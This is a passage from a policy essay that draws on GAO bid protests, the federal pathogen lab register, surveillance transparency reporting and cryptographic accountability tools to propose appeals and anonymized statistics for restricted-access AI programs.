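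Secrecy probably made the bad news easier to contain, because few independent analysts could see the figures and journalists had little to go on. But it can't be the whole explanation, since publicly known weapons programs also run late and over budget. Everyone between the analysts and Cheney had the necessary clearance. A cleared reviewer of an AI program who talks only to its managers would be in Cheney's position, so the reviewer should also question the staff who read the alerts and process the applications.

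Secrecy then limited what the courts could decide. The Navy demanded about $1.35 billion back from the contractors, who replied that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology. The government argued that a trial of that defense would reveal military secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that if secrets prevent a court from judging a plausible defense, neither side can get relief. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation. An AI applicant that the government refuses for classified reasons could face the same obstacle.

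### How a bid protest works

A bid protest avoids some of these problems because the person looking for mistakes works for the company that lost. The usual steps are:

1. The agency announces the winner and often explains to the losers how it rated their bids. A loser generally has 10 days to file a protest with GAO. If it files early enough, the agency normally has to suspend work on the new contract.
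2. Within 30 days, the agency answers the protest and produces the relevant documents, including its evaluation of the bids.
3. The protester's lawyers ask GAO for a protective order, a set of rules that lets approved people read confidential material.
4. The lawyers comment on the documents and can raise new objections based on what they have read.
5. GAO decides the case within 100 days. If it finds that a mistake harmed the protester, it "sustains" the protest and recommends a remedy. It publishes the decision, with confidential details removed.

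The protective order lets a losing bidder challenge an award even though the file is full of its competitors' secrets. According to GAO's guide to bid protests, the order gives access only to lawyers and the consultants they hire. Applicants must show that they take no part in competitive decisions, such as pricing, for a company that could benefit from the information, and that they are unlikely to disclose it by accident. They may not tell anyone outside the order, including their client, what they have read, a restriction the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a "cone of silence". The client has to trust the lawyer's judgment about documents it will never see, and it gets only redacted versions of much of the lawyer's own work.

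British special advocates work under similar restrictions, but a protester chooses its own lawyer and can keep talking to that lawyer about everything else in the case. If a protester has no lawyer, GAO usually doesn't issue a protective order. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency may then withhold the confidential parts from the protester, but GAO still reads them privately.

Lawyers sometimes break the rules. In a dispute over a Labor Department contract, excerpted by the contracting website Wifcon, GAO found that a protester's outside lawyer had seriously violated a protective order in an earlier case, but it refused to dismiss the company's new protest on that ground. GAO also interprets its admission test narrowly. When a winning bidder objected that the other side's lawyers had once represented a company the bidder now owned, GAO declined to consider the conflict, according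 to PubKGroup. An AI program would probably face the same objection, because the few lawyers who specialize in this area will have worked for many of the same companies.

### The Air Force's satellite terminals

One recent case resembles the favoritism that outsiders fear in AI access. The Air Force required bidders for a portable satellite terminal contract to have a particular certification for their equipment by the time they submitted their proposals. ATP Gov offered a fully certified terminal for about $300 million. iGov Technologies offered one for about $180 million that needed a modification and then recertification. The Air Force chose iGov and let it seek the certification later.

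GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024 because the Air Force had judged the bids by a different standard from the one it announced. ATP said it would have offered a more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait. By relaxing the rule for only one bidder, the Air Force lost the chance to see ATP's best offer. The cheaper terminal may well have been the better buy anyway, and the Air Force maintained that it also met more of the optional requirements.

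ATP had filed too late to stop work on the contract automatically, so iGov kept working during the protest. The Air Force then rejected GAO's recommendation to reconsider the award, citing costs, delays and national security. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but the law requires it to report such refusals to Congress. GAO published a full account of the case, including both companies' names and prices, and asked Congress to pass a bill compensating ATP for the cost of preparing its proposal.

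This was the only recommendation that an agency failed to implement fully in fiscal 2025, and GAO reported none in fiscal 2026.

### How often protesters get relief

The table uses figures from GAO (2025). The last column gives the share of protests in which the protester got some relief, either because GAO sustained the protest or because the agency took corrective action on its own, such as reevaluating the bids.

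| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Share of merits decisions sustained | Protesters who got relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

GAO sustained only 53 protests in 2025, but about half of protesters got some relief, mostly because the agency took corrective action before GAO ruled. Washington Technology's opinion article *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) takes the rate of relief as evidence that most protesters have legitimate complaints. The rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because agencies don't have to report why they took corrective action. Some will have found a real mistake, and others may have wanted to avoid contesting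 the protest. Relief also doesn't mean winning the contract, since a new evaluation can produce the same result.

The published decisions show what kinds of mistakes GAO finds. In 2025, the most common were unreasonable technical evaluations, unreasonable evaluations of cost or price, and unreasonable rejections of proposals. If an AI company had to publish why it lost appeals, applicants could similarly see what kinds of mistakes its reviewers make.

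### When the contract is classified

GAO also hears protests over classified contracts. The protective order covers commercial secrets, so to see classified material the lawyers also need security clearances and the agency's agreement that they need to see it. They read it in a secure facility. Protesters may not submit classified documents through GAO's online filing system. GAO has its own lawyers with clearances, and can put classified findings in a decision that the public never sees.

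Boeing's protest over the B-21 stealth bomber, one of the Pentagon's most secret purchases, followed this route. The Air Force chose Northrop Grumman in October 2015, Boeing protested the following month, and GAO rejected the protest in February 2016. The redacted decision that GAO published that October showed that Northrop's much lower price had been decisive, though outsiders still couldn't judge the technical comparison.

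In these cases, everyone knows that a competition took place. But if an agency invites only two companies to bid on a program it doesn't acknowledge, a third company can't protest, because it doesn't know about the competition.

### An appeal for refused AI applicants

GAO's protest system covers federal purchases, so a hospital that failed to become a trusted partner, or that OpenAI refused, couldn't use it. An AI company could set up its own version. In the invented program, with 200 participants and 700 refusals, it might work like this:

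| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company tells the applicant which criterion it failed and on what evidence | With the refusal |
| Appeal | The applicant files its application, the refusal and a short explanation of the mistake | 10 days |
| Records | The company gives an outside reviewer the applicant's file, its staff's notes and access to the register | 3 days |
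| Comparison | The reviewer picks ten participants that came closest to failing the same criterion | 3 days |
| Argument | The applicant's adviser reads the evidence, under a confidentiality agreement, and comments | 4 days |
| Decision | The reviewer decides whether the company applied the criterion as written and as it did for others | 4 days |

The reviewer should choose the ten files, because the company would be tempted to pick participants that had passed easily. To choose them, the reviewer needs the whole register and a way to check that it is complete.

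The adviser would be a lawyer or security specialist who doesn't work for a competitor. They would see the evidence on the disputed criterion with the participants' names removed. Removing names matters more here than in a bid protest, where the adviser usually learns about a few bidders. An adviser who handled 20 appeals could see up to 200 files, which might be the entire register. The company could use new code names in each case and limit how many appeals one adviser handles.

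A company refuses some applicants because it suspects they are fronts for criminals or a foreign government. An impostor could use an appeal to learn what gave it away. In those cases, the company could withhold the evidence from the adviser as well, as long as the reviewer read it, much as GAO reads what an agency withholds.

Suppose a water company appeals because the operator refused it for having no security staff on site at night. The public decision might read:

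> A utility appealed after the company refused its application under the staffing criterion. The company had accepted on-call contractors from three of the ten participants examined, but not from this applicant. The reviewer recommended that different staff reassess the application, and the company has done so.

This decision doesn't say whether the utility got in, because that could make a new participant easy to identify. GAO names the protester in its decisions, as in *The Ross Group Construction Corporation LLC* (2026), about a builder that an agency had excluded from a competition. A utility would have good reason to avoid being named, because attackers would learn that it had recently lacked both the model and a night shift. The operator could publish such decisions in quarterly batches, along with how many appeals were filed, how many it conceded, how many the reviewer upheld and any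 recommendations it ignored.

The reviewer would judge only whether the company followed its criteria, and organizations that never applied would have nothing to appeal. But outsiders would get a published finding about a real refusal from someone who had compared the files.

### Cost, delay and the lack of a legal duty

An appeal system would cost money, and small applicants might not be able to afford an adviser. If 5 percent of the 700 refused applicants appealed, the reviewer would have 35 cases. At 40 hours each, they would take 1,400 hours, less than a year's work for one person. If the company also paid for 20 hours of advice per case at $500 an hour, that would add $350,000, about a third of one percent of the usage credits that Anthropic offered Glasswing's first participants. But more applicants might appeal if it were free, and the reviewer would need a way to dismiss hopeless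 cases quickly. *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025) reports that protest filings have fallen 39 percent since 2016, so federal bidders don't seem to be flooding the system.

Delay is a more serious objection. A protest can hold up a contract for 100 days, and a pause in AI access would leave defenders without a tool they urgently need. But an AI company can usually admit a wrongly refused applicant without removing anyone else, so other participants could keep their access during an appeal. The applicant's own wait matters more. The invented procedure takes up to 24 days, which is reasonable for a program that lasts many months. But OpenAI's first 20 customers for GPT-5.6 had only a 13-day head start, so any appeal would have come too late to help. The reviewer could still publish a finding, which might affect how the company chose customers next time.

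Anthropic already lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, and many will prefer to supply a missing document rather than dispute the refusal. A new application doesn't help a company that met the criteria the first time, because the same staff can repeat the mistake.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can make a private company do any of this. Congress requires federal agencies by law to produce their records. A losing bidder can also take its case to the Court of Federal Claims, where protests have been increasing, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*. AI applicants have no such right, and the executive order on trusted partners explicitly does not create one.

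A company could voluntarily promise an appeal in its application terms, and a refused applicant might be able to enforce that promise as a contract. A credible appeal would help OpenAI and Anthropic answer accusations of favoritism, but they could write the terms narrowly or withdraw them for the next model. Agencies nearly always follow GAO's recommendations, which aren't binding either, but agencies depend on Congress for their budgets. An AI company that ignored its reviewer would risk only bad publicity unless a legislature, or a government that buys its models, required the appeal.

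Where the government takes part in the decision, as it does for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, Congress could give the job to GAO. GAO already has lawyers with security clearances, rules for handling competitors' secrets and a 100-day deadline that it meets. It would need a much shorter deadline and a new law allowing it to examine Anthropic's part of the file.

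## Dangerous pathogens: a confidential register with public totals

Outsiders learn about only one refusal from each appeal, so they need regular totals to judge a whole program. The US government has published such totals since 2016 for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to these materials, keeps the laboratories' names secret. It had 230 laboratories on its register at the end of 2024, close to the 200 participants in the invented AI program.

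### How a laboratory gets access

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program together under a 2002 law. According to the program's annual report for 2024, a laboratory lists in its application the pathogens it wants, the people who will handle them, the planned work and the rooms. Inspectors visit to check this information before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory typically has to renew every three years.

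The FBI also checks each person against criminal, immigration and other government databases. The law bars some groups outright, such as people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Officials may refuse people whom the government reasonably suspects of terrorism or of being agents of a foreign power. Anyone they refuse can ask for a review and then go to court. Officials may rely on secret evidence in the review.

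Once a laboratory is registered, inspectors can arrive unannounced. The laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss (material it can't account for) or release (a worker was exposed or something escaped primary containment). If the program finds serious problems, it can monitor a voluntary plan to correct them, suspend or revoke the registration, or refer the laboratory to investigators for a possible fine of up to $500,000.

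### What the law hides

Subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* bars federal agencies from releasing records under the Freedom of Information Act that identify a registered laboratory, show which pathogens it holds or describe its security measures. Agencies must also withhold laboratories' notifications of thefts, losses and releases. They withhold the identifying parts of inspection reports only if they decide that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

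The confidentiality rule doesn't cover summary statistics, and it gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress. A 2022 amendment also requires the health secretary to tell two committees within 72 hours of learning of any theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory. The confidentiality rule binds only certain federal agencies, so a state university can't rely on it to keep its own records secret.

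Secrecy is more justified for these laboratories than for most AI participants, because a thief could use a public list to find anthrax. But many of these laboratories publish research on the pathogens they work with, so their names are often easy to guess.

### The figures for 2024

| | Total | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Registered laboratories | 230 | 82 academic, 66 state or local government, 39 commercial, 31 federal, 12 private nonprofit |
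| New applications reviewed | 15 | 7 approved, 2 withdrawn, 6 undecided |
| People with access | 8,902 | The program granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals during the year |
| People refused | 18 | 7 unlawfully in the US, 6 convictions, 3 drug use, 1 indictment, 1 mental health ruling |
| Inspections | 196 | 141 checks of high-risk areas, 24 renewals, 15 changes to a registration, 9 maximum-containment laboratories, 5 new laboratories, 2 compliance reviews |
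| Thefts and losses | 9 | 0 thefts, 9 losses |
| Releases | 273 | 83 at registered laboratories, 190 elsewhere |
| Enforcement | 2 | 1 new correction plan, 1 referral, no suspensions or revocations |

A reader can conclude that the controls operate, because inspectors visit often and the FBI turns some people away for stated reasons. The 18 refusals are only about 0.4 percent of the year's decisions, perhaps because laboratories don't nominate people who would obviously fail. Four of the 18 appealed and none succeeded. The program doesn't publish a separate count of people refused on suspicion of terrorism, which is the category most open to error.

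None of the new applications were refused, but two were withdrawn, including one that had been pending since 2019. The program doesn't explain why. A withdrawal can amount to a refusal, as can the return of an export application without action.

Of the 273 releases, registered laboratories had 83, or about one for every three laboratories. The other 190 came from places such as hospital laboratories, which may handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. Without this breakdown, readers could seriously overestimate the rate at registered laboratories, because 273 is more than one release per registered laboratory. The program reports that none of the releases made anyone ill.

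The lack of thefts is less reassuring than it looks. The program attributes eight of the nine losses to poor record-keeping, probably correctly, but a careful thief would try to make a theft look like a clerical error. A thief also might not need to take a whole vial, because bacteria can be grown from a tiny sample.

The totals also don't show whether any laboratory failed repeatedly. The 83 releases could have happened at 83 laboratories or at ten. The report's entity counts may not help, because the program may have counted releases and called them entities. The report mentions medical care for 69 people from "41 registered entities" and 876 people from "190 non-registered entities". Those 41 and 190 entities add up to 231, which is exactly the number of releases that exposed someone.

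### How hidden problems came out

The government began publishing these totals after two years of embarrassing discoveries. In July 2014, *Pathogen Mishaps Rise as Regulators Stay Clear* (Grady, 2014) described recent mistakes with anthrax, flu and smallpox at federal laboratories as a tiny fraction of the hundreds that had occurred in recent years. Officially, only the CDC and a site in Russia still held smallpox virus, but the Food and Drug Administration discovered that it had left some in a refrigerator at the National Institutes of Health since the 1970s, according to National Geographic (2016). An inspector who checked every vial on the register would have missed this stock because it was not listed.

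The next month, Young (2014) reported in USA Today that investigators had confirmed infections or illness among laboratory workers in five incidents. All the workers recovered. In its 2024 report, the program states that work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public since 2003. Both accounts can be true, because the program's statement leaves out workers who fell ill and recovered.

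USA Today's larger investigation, *Inside America's secretive biolabs* (May 2015), uncovered hundreds of accidents, safety violations and near misses, according to 13News Now's report of the same name. Reporters met secrecy even where the law didn't require it. The University of Hawaii, a state institution, cited the federal confidentiality rule among its reasons for withholding records of safety violations.

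The CDC, which helps run the program, also has its own laboratories. It had refused to discuss their enforcement history, but USA Today eventually obtained records of it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to CIDRAP's *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016* (2016). The CDC then confirmed to CBS News that its laboratories had been sanctioned six times, including three cases that involved sending pathogens it had not properly killed to places not approved to receive them. According to a lawmaker cited by the Center for Public Integrity (2017), the CDC had more violations than any other organization in the program. Outsiders could not have learned that from a total for all federal laboratories.

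### The anthrax shipments from Dugway

The largest known failure was discovered in May 2015, when a private company received live anthrax spores, which should have been dead, from an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In July, the Pentagon counted 86 laboratories that had received live spores directly from Dugway, The Scientist reported. The final count was 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors from 2004 through 2015, according to GAO. The U.S. Army found that the shipments went to all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

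A Pentagon review partly blamed gaps in scientific knowledge. Dugway used radiation to kill the spores, but the method did not always work, and its tests missed the spores that survived. The CDC suspended Dugway's registration that August, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Army report*, after the public knew about the shipments.

The program's annual totals cover only the incidents that someone notices. If the program had published them from 2004, they would not have included these shipments, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

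GAO then looked for similar cases. Its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports 21 incidents from 2003 through 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill pathogens completely. The program had counted only 10, partly because its reporting form didn't ask about this kind of failure.

GAO also found uneven enforcement. The program had referred several laboratories to investigators over such incidents, but it did not refer two 2014 cases at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the only fine for any of these shipments was $150,000, against a private laboratory. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) concluded that the program was not structurally independent of some of the laboratories it oversaw.

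### Whether public reporting improved

Regulators released their first public report in June 2016 in response to a White House call for greater transparency, WKYC reported. It covered 2015 and included 12 losses and 199 possible exposures, according to CIDRAP's *Federal report discloses incidents in high-containment labs*. The report did not name the laboratories the program had suspended. Britain, by contrast, was posting enforcement actions online, the Center for Public Integrity reported in 2017.

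The audits mostly improved what the regulators know. In November 2017, the program added "inactivation failure" to its reporting form. A month later, it adopted a procedure under which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture lead inspections of each other's laboratories. It also wrote criteria for deciding which violations to refer. But the 2024 report doesn't break down releases by cause, so the public still can't tell whether failures like Dugway's have become rarer.

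Congress receives a separate annual report on thefts, losses and releases. The group Judicial Watch obtained the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) through a Freedom of Information Act request.

### An annual table for an AI access program

An AI company could publish a similar table without naming any participants. This one uses the invented program and assumes it took no new applications after June. The figures for incidents and screening are also invented.

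| | Figure for the year | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | Include organizations that later withdrew |
| Participants | 200 admitted, 198 at year-end | Also give totals by broad sector |
| Refusals | 700: 330 for weak security, 250 for no qualifying work, 120 for unconfirmed identity or ownership | Use the published criteria, with one main reason each |
| Withdrawn, returned or undecided | 0 | Keep separate from refusals |
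| Individual users screened | 2,400 approved, 12 refused | Count each person once |
| Inspections | 12 visits, 3 of which found a problem | Say how many were unannounced |
| Accounts suspended | 31, at 9 participants | Include temporary suspensions |
| Participants expelled | 2 | Give the rule each one broke |
| Incidents | 22: 5 uses by unauthorized people, 7 by authorized users breaking the rules, 10 lost or stolen logins with no known misuse | Include the company's own staff and suppliers |
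| Repeat incidents | 3 participants accounted for 9 of the 22 | Count participants, not reports |
| Who noticed first | Company 12, participants 8, outsiders 2 | Name the first to notice, not the first to investigate |
| Time to detection | Median 3 days, longest 140 days | Start from the first misuse |
| Corrections to earlier years | None yet | Add late discoveries to the year in which they began |

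The row for repeat incidents fills the main gap in the pathogen report. Nobody could identify the three participants from it, but a journalist could ask why the company had kept them in the program. The row on who noticed first would help outsiders judge the company's monitoring, which was in doubt after a reporter revealed the unauthorized use of Mythos. Some of the smaller counts could still identify a participant, so the company might have to combine those counts.

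The company should publish the longest time to detection as well as the median. If it found 21 incidents within two days and another after 11 years, as at Dugway, the median would still be two days or less. The Federal Select Agent Program already publishes both an average and a range for its own inspection reports. Its summary for 2025 reports that it issued 164 of them in an average of 19 business days, with a range of 1 to 57. Twenty were late, 19 of them because of a government shutdown. The program doesn't publish how long laboratories take to notice a loss or release.

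A company that never looked for misuse could report few incidents and fast detection, because undetected incidents would be missing from both figures. To guard against this, the company could hire testers to misuse 20 accounts without warning its monitoring staff, then publish how many of those accounts the staff caught and how quickly.

An AI company would also have to report more often, preferably quarterly. The pathogen program released its 2024 figures on September 10, 2025, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. With the same delay, a report on the early months of Glasswing would appear in September 2027, long after participants had moved to newer models.

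### Who compiles the figures

The main difference is that a government with inspection powers compiles the pathogen figures. Laboratories must legally report incidents, and inspectors can compare those reports with what they find in the freezers. An AI company would compile figures about its own customers and monitoring, and every incident it admitted would make it look worse. An independent examiner should therefore check the table against the access logs before the company publishes it. These logs could be more complete than a laboratory's inventory.

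The examiner would still depend on participants to report some problems, such as an employee sharing a login. Participants may keep quiet if they expect to lose access, and an AI company can't fine them as the government can fine a laboratory. The Select Agent Program lets a laboratory with serious but not immediately dangerous problems agree to a correction plan, which sets dates for fixing them under close monitoring. Two laboratories had such plans in 2024. An AI company could partly solve the reporting problem by offering the same arrangement to participants who report their own mistakes, and it could publish the number of plans each year.

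## Secret surveillance orders: ranges, statistics and cryptographic proofs

A total without names can still reveal a secret if it is precise enough, so US law limits how precisely technology companies may report the number of national security orders they receive. These orders require a company to hand over users' data and usually forbid it to tell anyone. The FBI issues some of them as national security letters, to get information such as subscriber and billing records. Others are issued under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which has its own secret court, and can also cover the content of messages.

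### What companies may report

Until 2014, even the number of orders a company received was classified. After Edward Snowden leaked classified documents in 2013, the government began to let companies publish approximate figures, and Congress wrote the arrangement into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Title 50 of the U.S. Code gives a company under a gag order four options for reporting these figures.

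| How often | Width of the ranges | What the company counts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 1,000 | Letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders separately, with some further detail | None for letters, 180 days for FISA orders |
| Twice a year | 500 | The same three groups, with less detail | The same |
| Twice a year | 250 | Everything combined | None |
| Once a year | 100 | Everything combined | One year |

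Under the first two options, a company must wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order for a new product. Every range starts at zero, so a company that received three orders publishes the same range as one that received none.

AI companies use these ranges too. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives exact figures for ordinary requests in the second half of 2025, including 224 for information such as names and payment details and 75 for content. For national security requests, it gives only "0-249". Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* uses the annual option and gives "0-99" for 2024. Both ranges include zero, so outsiders can't tell whether either company received any national security requests.

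Outsiders also can't see most changes in the number of national security requests. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI received 620 ordinary requests for non-content information in the first half of 2026, almost three times as many as in the previous six months. If its national security requests had grown from 50 to 140 over the same period, the published range would have stayed the same.

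### The government's own totals

The government publishes much more precise figures about its own surveillance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that they had 349,823 targets in 2025 under Section 702 of FISA, which covers foreigners abroad. It also reports three orders for business records and one order, with one target, for a device that logs whom someone contacts.

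The government can safely publish a count of one because the figure covers the whole country, so nobody can work out from it which company received the order. If a small email provider published the same number, its customers would know that the government was watching one of them.

The report also shows why totals need explanatory notes. The National Security Agency revealed the identities of 24,487 Americans and other U.S. persons in 2025 after requests from other agencies, up from 12,873 in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single intelligence report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. An AI company whose incident count doubled because of one careless participant could similarly explain the increase without naming the participant.

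### Twitter's failed challenge

In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros, and narrower ranges such as 1–24. The FBI replied that the figures were classified. Twitter sued that October, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it more than eight years later in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023).

An FBI official told the court that exact figures would reveal whether the government's interest in a platform was growing, whether it was collecting the content of messages, and whether it had used a particular kind of order at all. Terrorists and spies could then choose the safest service. If Twitter published such figures, other companies would want to do the same, and adversaries could compare the companies' figures.

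The judges required the government to show that its restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and decided that it had. They relied mainly on classified evidence that Twitter never saw. One of Twitter's outside lawyers had passed a background check, but the government still refused access because the lawyer had no "need to know". Twitter was worse off than the campaigners in the Saudi arms case, whose special advocates could read and challenge the secret evidence.

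The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Twitter in court, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*.

The FBI's argument applies only partly to AI access. A spy who learns that the government is watching one messaging service can move to another. For an AI access program, publishing the number of participants is risky mainly when the count is small, since an attacker gains very little from learning that a program has 200 participants rather than 180.

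### How a count identifies a participant

Suppose the invented program publishes a monthly total for each sector. It reports 11 water companies at the end of May and 12 at the end of June. If all 120 water applicants had applied by the end of May, the new participant could be any of the 109 then waiting. But on June 20, a local newspaper reports that Alder Valley Water is hiring engineers to fix flaws found by "a new AI system". Anyone who combines that report with the two totals can make a good guess that Alder Valley Water is the new participant, even though nobody has leaked the register.

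A count of 1 in a breakdown by country can identify a participant even without news reports, and other tables can then reveal more about that participant. For example, if another table shows a suspended account at a water company in a country with only one participating water company, outsiders learn that this company had a security problem.

### Ranges and hidden cells

The invented program could report its sectors in ranges, but ranges as wide as the American ones would make the figures useless. In ranges of 250, the whole program would appear as "0–249". Ranges of five would work much better, showing water as 10–14 participants out of 120 applicants (8 to 12 percent) and communications as 50–54 out of 180 (28 to 30 percent). Outsiders would still see the gap between the two sectors, and a twelfth water company would not change the published range. A fifteenth would change it, so the AI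 company should not update the figures every month.

Another remedy is to hide small counts, but readers may be able to work out a hidden count by subtracting the visible ones from the total. In this table, the 12 water companies are in three countries.

| Country | True count | One cell hidden | Two cells hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | Hidden |
| C | 1 | Hidden | Hidden |
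| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the company hides only one cell, a reader can subtract 6 and 5 from the total of 12 to recover the missing 1. Hiding a second cell leaves the reader knowing only that B and C have six between them. The company would also have to check every other table it publishes, because a total for country C in a different table could let a reader work out the hidden numbers.

### Random noise

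The third remedy is to add a random number to each count before publishing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much protection this gives. For two registers that are identical except that one includes Alder Valley Water, a publication method meets the standard if every possible result is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely with either register as with the other. The company chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy.

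The noise for a simple count usually comes from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centered on zero, with a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε. If ε is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and seeing the published count can multiply an attacker's odds that someone is a participant by at most e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65. An attacker who gave Alder Valley a 50 percent chance of being a participant could then raise that estimate to at most 62 percent.

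| True count | Standard deviation as a share of the count | Where the published figure falls 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.4% | 194 to 206 |
| 12 | 24% | 6 to 18 |
| 3 | 94% | –3 to 9 |

The noise barely affects the total of 200, but it makes a count of 3 unreliable, because the result would be zero or less about 11 percent of the time. No other choice of noise avoids this, since any method that hides whether one company is present must also blur the difference between 3 and 2.

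Repeated reports weaken the protection. If the company published the same count 12 times with fresh noise, an attacker could average the results and cut the noise's standard deviation from 2.8 to about 0.8. To keep ε at 0.5 for the whole year, the company would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 34 to each monthly report, nearly three times the number of water companies.

Noise also lets a dishonest company pass off an invented figure as random error, because outsiders can't tell the two apart. For a program with only 200 participants, quarterly figures in narrow ranges would probably be more useful. Noise is better suited to large counts, such as the number of individual users.

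### Proofs about secret court orders

All of these remedies protect participants, but outsiders still have to trust whoever did the counting. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that would reduce the need for such trust in ordinary criminal investigations, where US judges secretly order technology companies to hand over users' data. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts often forget to unseal these orders, so that temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order. The system was meant to give the public stronger evidence than the cover sheets would, while revealing less.

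Everyone involved would post to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

1. The judge signs an order, then posts a commitment to it (as Anthropic does for software flaws) and the date on which the secrecy ends.
2. The police or another agency sends the company a request for data. It posts a commitment to the request, with a proof that the request matches an order from a judge.
3. The company hands over the data and posts a commitment to its response, with a proof that it gave only what the order covered.
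4. When the secrecy ends, anyone can ask the court for the order and check it against the commitment.

The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the agency can prove that the email address in its request is the one the judge approved, without revealing the address. Software turns the claim into a large set of equations. Only someone who knows records that satisfy all of them can produce a valid proof, and random values hide those records. If the agency changed the address after the judge signed, it would have no practical way to produce a proof that passes the public check.

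If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that its request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders.

### Adding up records without pooling them

Courts could also publish joint statistics without showing one another their records. Each judge would split a number into random-looking shares and send each share to a different server. This simplified example has two judges and three servers.

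| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, 7 orders | 52 | –31 | –14 | 7 |
| Judge B, 4 orders | 18 | 25 | –39 | 4 |
| Sum | 70 | –6 | –53 | 11 |

Each server adds up the shares it received and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 11, the correct total, but no server has learned how many orders either judge signed. In the full design, 12 regional appeals courts would run the servers, and the judges' numbers would stay secret as long as at least one court was honest and had not been hacked.

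Frankle and colleagues built a prototype and measured its speed:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Add up figures from 1,000 judges | Less than 20 seconds |
| Count how many of about 250 judges exceeded a threshold | Tens of minutes |
| Create one proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Check one proof | A few thousandths of a second to a third of a second |
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |

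These speeds are good enough for a report that appears twice a year. But the researchers simulated all the courts on a single computer with random data, so the test is weak evidence of how well real courts would cope. Judge Smith called the system a "proof of concept" in the announcement from MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018).

AI companies could use joint addition to publish industry-wide figures. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could add up the water utilities in their programs without telling one another how many each had admitted. The total would be larger than any one AI company's count and therefore less likely to identify a participant. However, simple addition would double-count any utility with access to two companies' models.

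Joint computation hides the numbers that go in, but people can still infer things from the result. A combined total of one, for example, could identify a participant. The researchers warned that publishing statistics too often could also reveal information about particular investigations.

### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) applies similar tools to decisions computers make about people, such as who gets a visa or a loan. It aims to let each person confirm that the decision-maker fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. The paper calls this property procedural regularity.

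For the invented program, it could work like this:

1. Before applications open, the company publishes its criteria as a precise rule and commits to it.
2. For each of the 900 applications, it publishes a commitment to the evidence and the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule, applied to that evidence, gives that decision.
4. It sends each applicant the evidence and the random value behind that applicant's own commitment.

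Anyone could then check that all 900 proofs refer to the same rule. Checking them would take about five minutes in total, even if each took as long as the slowest proof in the court prototype. Creating them at two minutes each would take 30 hours on one machine. These times are only rough guides, because an admissions rule would need different proofs. The company should publish the commitments in batches, because a new entry on the day a utility announced an AI project would be as revealing as a monthly total.

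Someone outside the company would have to help set up the proof system. The kind of proof used in the court prototype depends on secret random values, and anyone who kept them could create valid-looking proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues recommend that several reputable institutions generate the values together. This is safe if at least one of them is honest and destroys its part.

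A bigger obstacle is that many admission criteria require human judgment. A computer can check that a utility serves at least 250,000 people, but not that its security team is "good enough". If an employee makes that judgment and ticks a box, the proof shows only that the employee ticked the box. To use such proofs, a company would need more objective criteria, which could help applicants but might also exclude good organizations with unusual qualifications.

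The method can also work for a lottery. If 1,000 organizations qualify for 20 places, the company could commit to a secret random number and then combine it with one that an outside body draws in public. Neither the company nor the outside body could choose the winners alone, and the company could prove that it had followed the result.

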